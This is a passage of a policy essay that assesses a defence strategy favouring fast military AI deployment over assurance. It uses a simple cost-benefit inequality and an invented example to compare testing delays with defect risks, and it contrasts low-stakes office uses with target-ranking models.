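Hegseth's strategy rests on the claim that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Part of the case for speed is well supported. Slow security approval leaves soldiers using software several versions old, with faults the supplier may have fixed long ago. Kane and Chaudhry, who criticise the strategy, agree that many of the barriers to speed were long overdue for removal. Slow updates also contributed to Maven's early failures in Ukraine.

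There is less evidence for the larger claim that delay leads to deaths and lost military advantage. The strategy does not estimate the loss from a month's delay or the harm from using a faulty system for a month. The claim is still plausible, and a force facing an enemy with faster drones could hardly ignore it.

Suppose a system would save $b$ lives a month and testing would delay it by $d$ months. Let $p$ be the probability that it has a serious defect, $s$ the chance that testing finds the defect, and $H$ the number of deaths the defect would cause before anyone noticed it in use. Testing first saves more lives than it costs if

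$$p \, s \, H > b \, d$$

In an invented example, a system would save 2 lives a month and testing would delay it by three months, so waiting would lose 6 lives. If the chance of a defect is 20 percent, testing finds 70 percent of defects and an undetected one would kill 40 people, testing saves an average of 5.6 lives. The army should then deploy at once, but the margin is small. If better tools cut the delay to one month and find as many defects, waiting loses only 2 lives and testing is clearly worthwhile. The need for speed is therefore often a reason to test faster, which takes more testers and equipment. The strategy's measures cover the delay ($d$) in detail, but nobody publishes estimates of the chance of a defect ($p$), the share of defects that testing finds ($s$) or the harm an undetected defect would do ($H$).

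Kane and Chaudhry argue the opposite, that weak assurance slows adoption, because operators learn not to trust a model and stop using it when nobody has mapped how it fails. The 2022 Pathway started from the same idea. Horowitz and Kahn's experiment gives it some support, since participants relied more on an adviser described as well tested. But participants were responding to the description, and an untested system described the same way would presumably have had the same effect.

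Maven's user numbers, however, doubled during 2026 without any public evidence of better accuracy. People evidently adopt a system without strong assurance if it saves them time, and perhaps if their commanders expect them to, so weak assurance may not slow adoption much at first. The greater danger is that people rely on a system more than its record justifies and then, after a disaster, stop using it even for the tasks it does well.

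Removing barriers hasn't guaranteed speed either. The department missed its July deadline for demonstrating the priority projects, even though a board could already waive most of the rules. Kane and Chaudhry don't show that poor assurance caused the delay, and new projects run late for many other reasons.

A single deadline also applies to very different uses. In 30 days a team can put thousands of written questions to a language model, but it would have to fly ten trials a day without a failure to reach the 299 that support a claim of 99 percent reliability. One of the strategy's projects, GenAI.mil, is meant to give AI models to three million staff, many of whom will use them for letters and summaries, where a mistake usually wastes an hour of somebody's time. The same deadline applies to a model that ranks targets. The department could require test evidence before releasing that model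 without delaying the ones used for letters.
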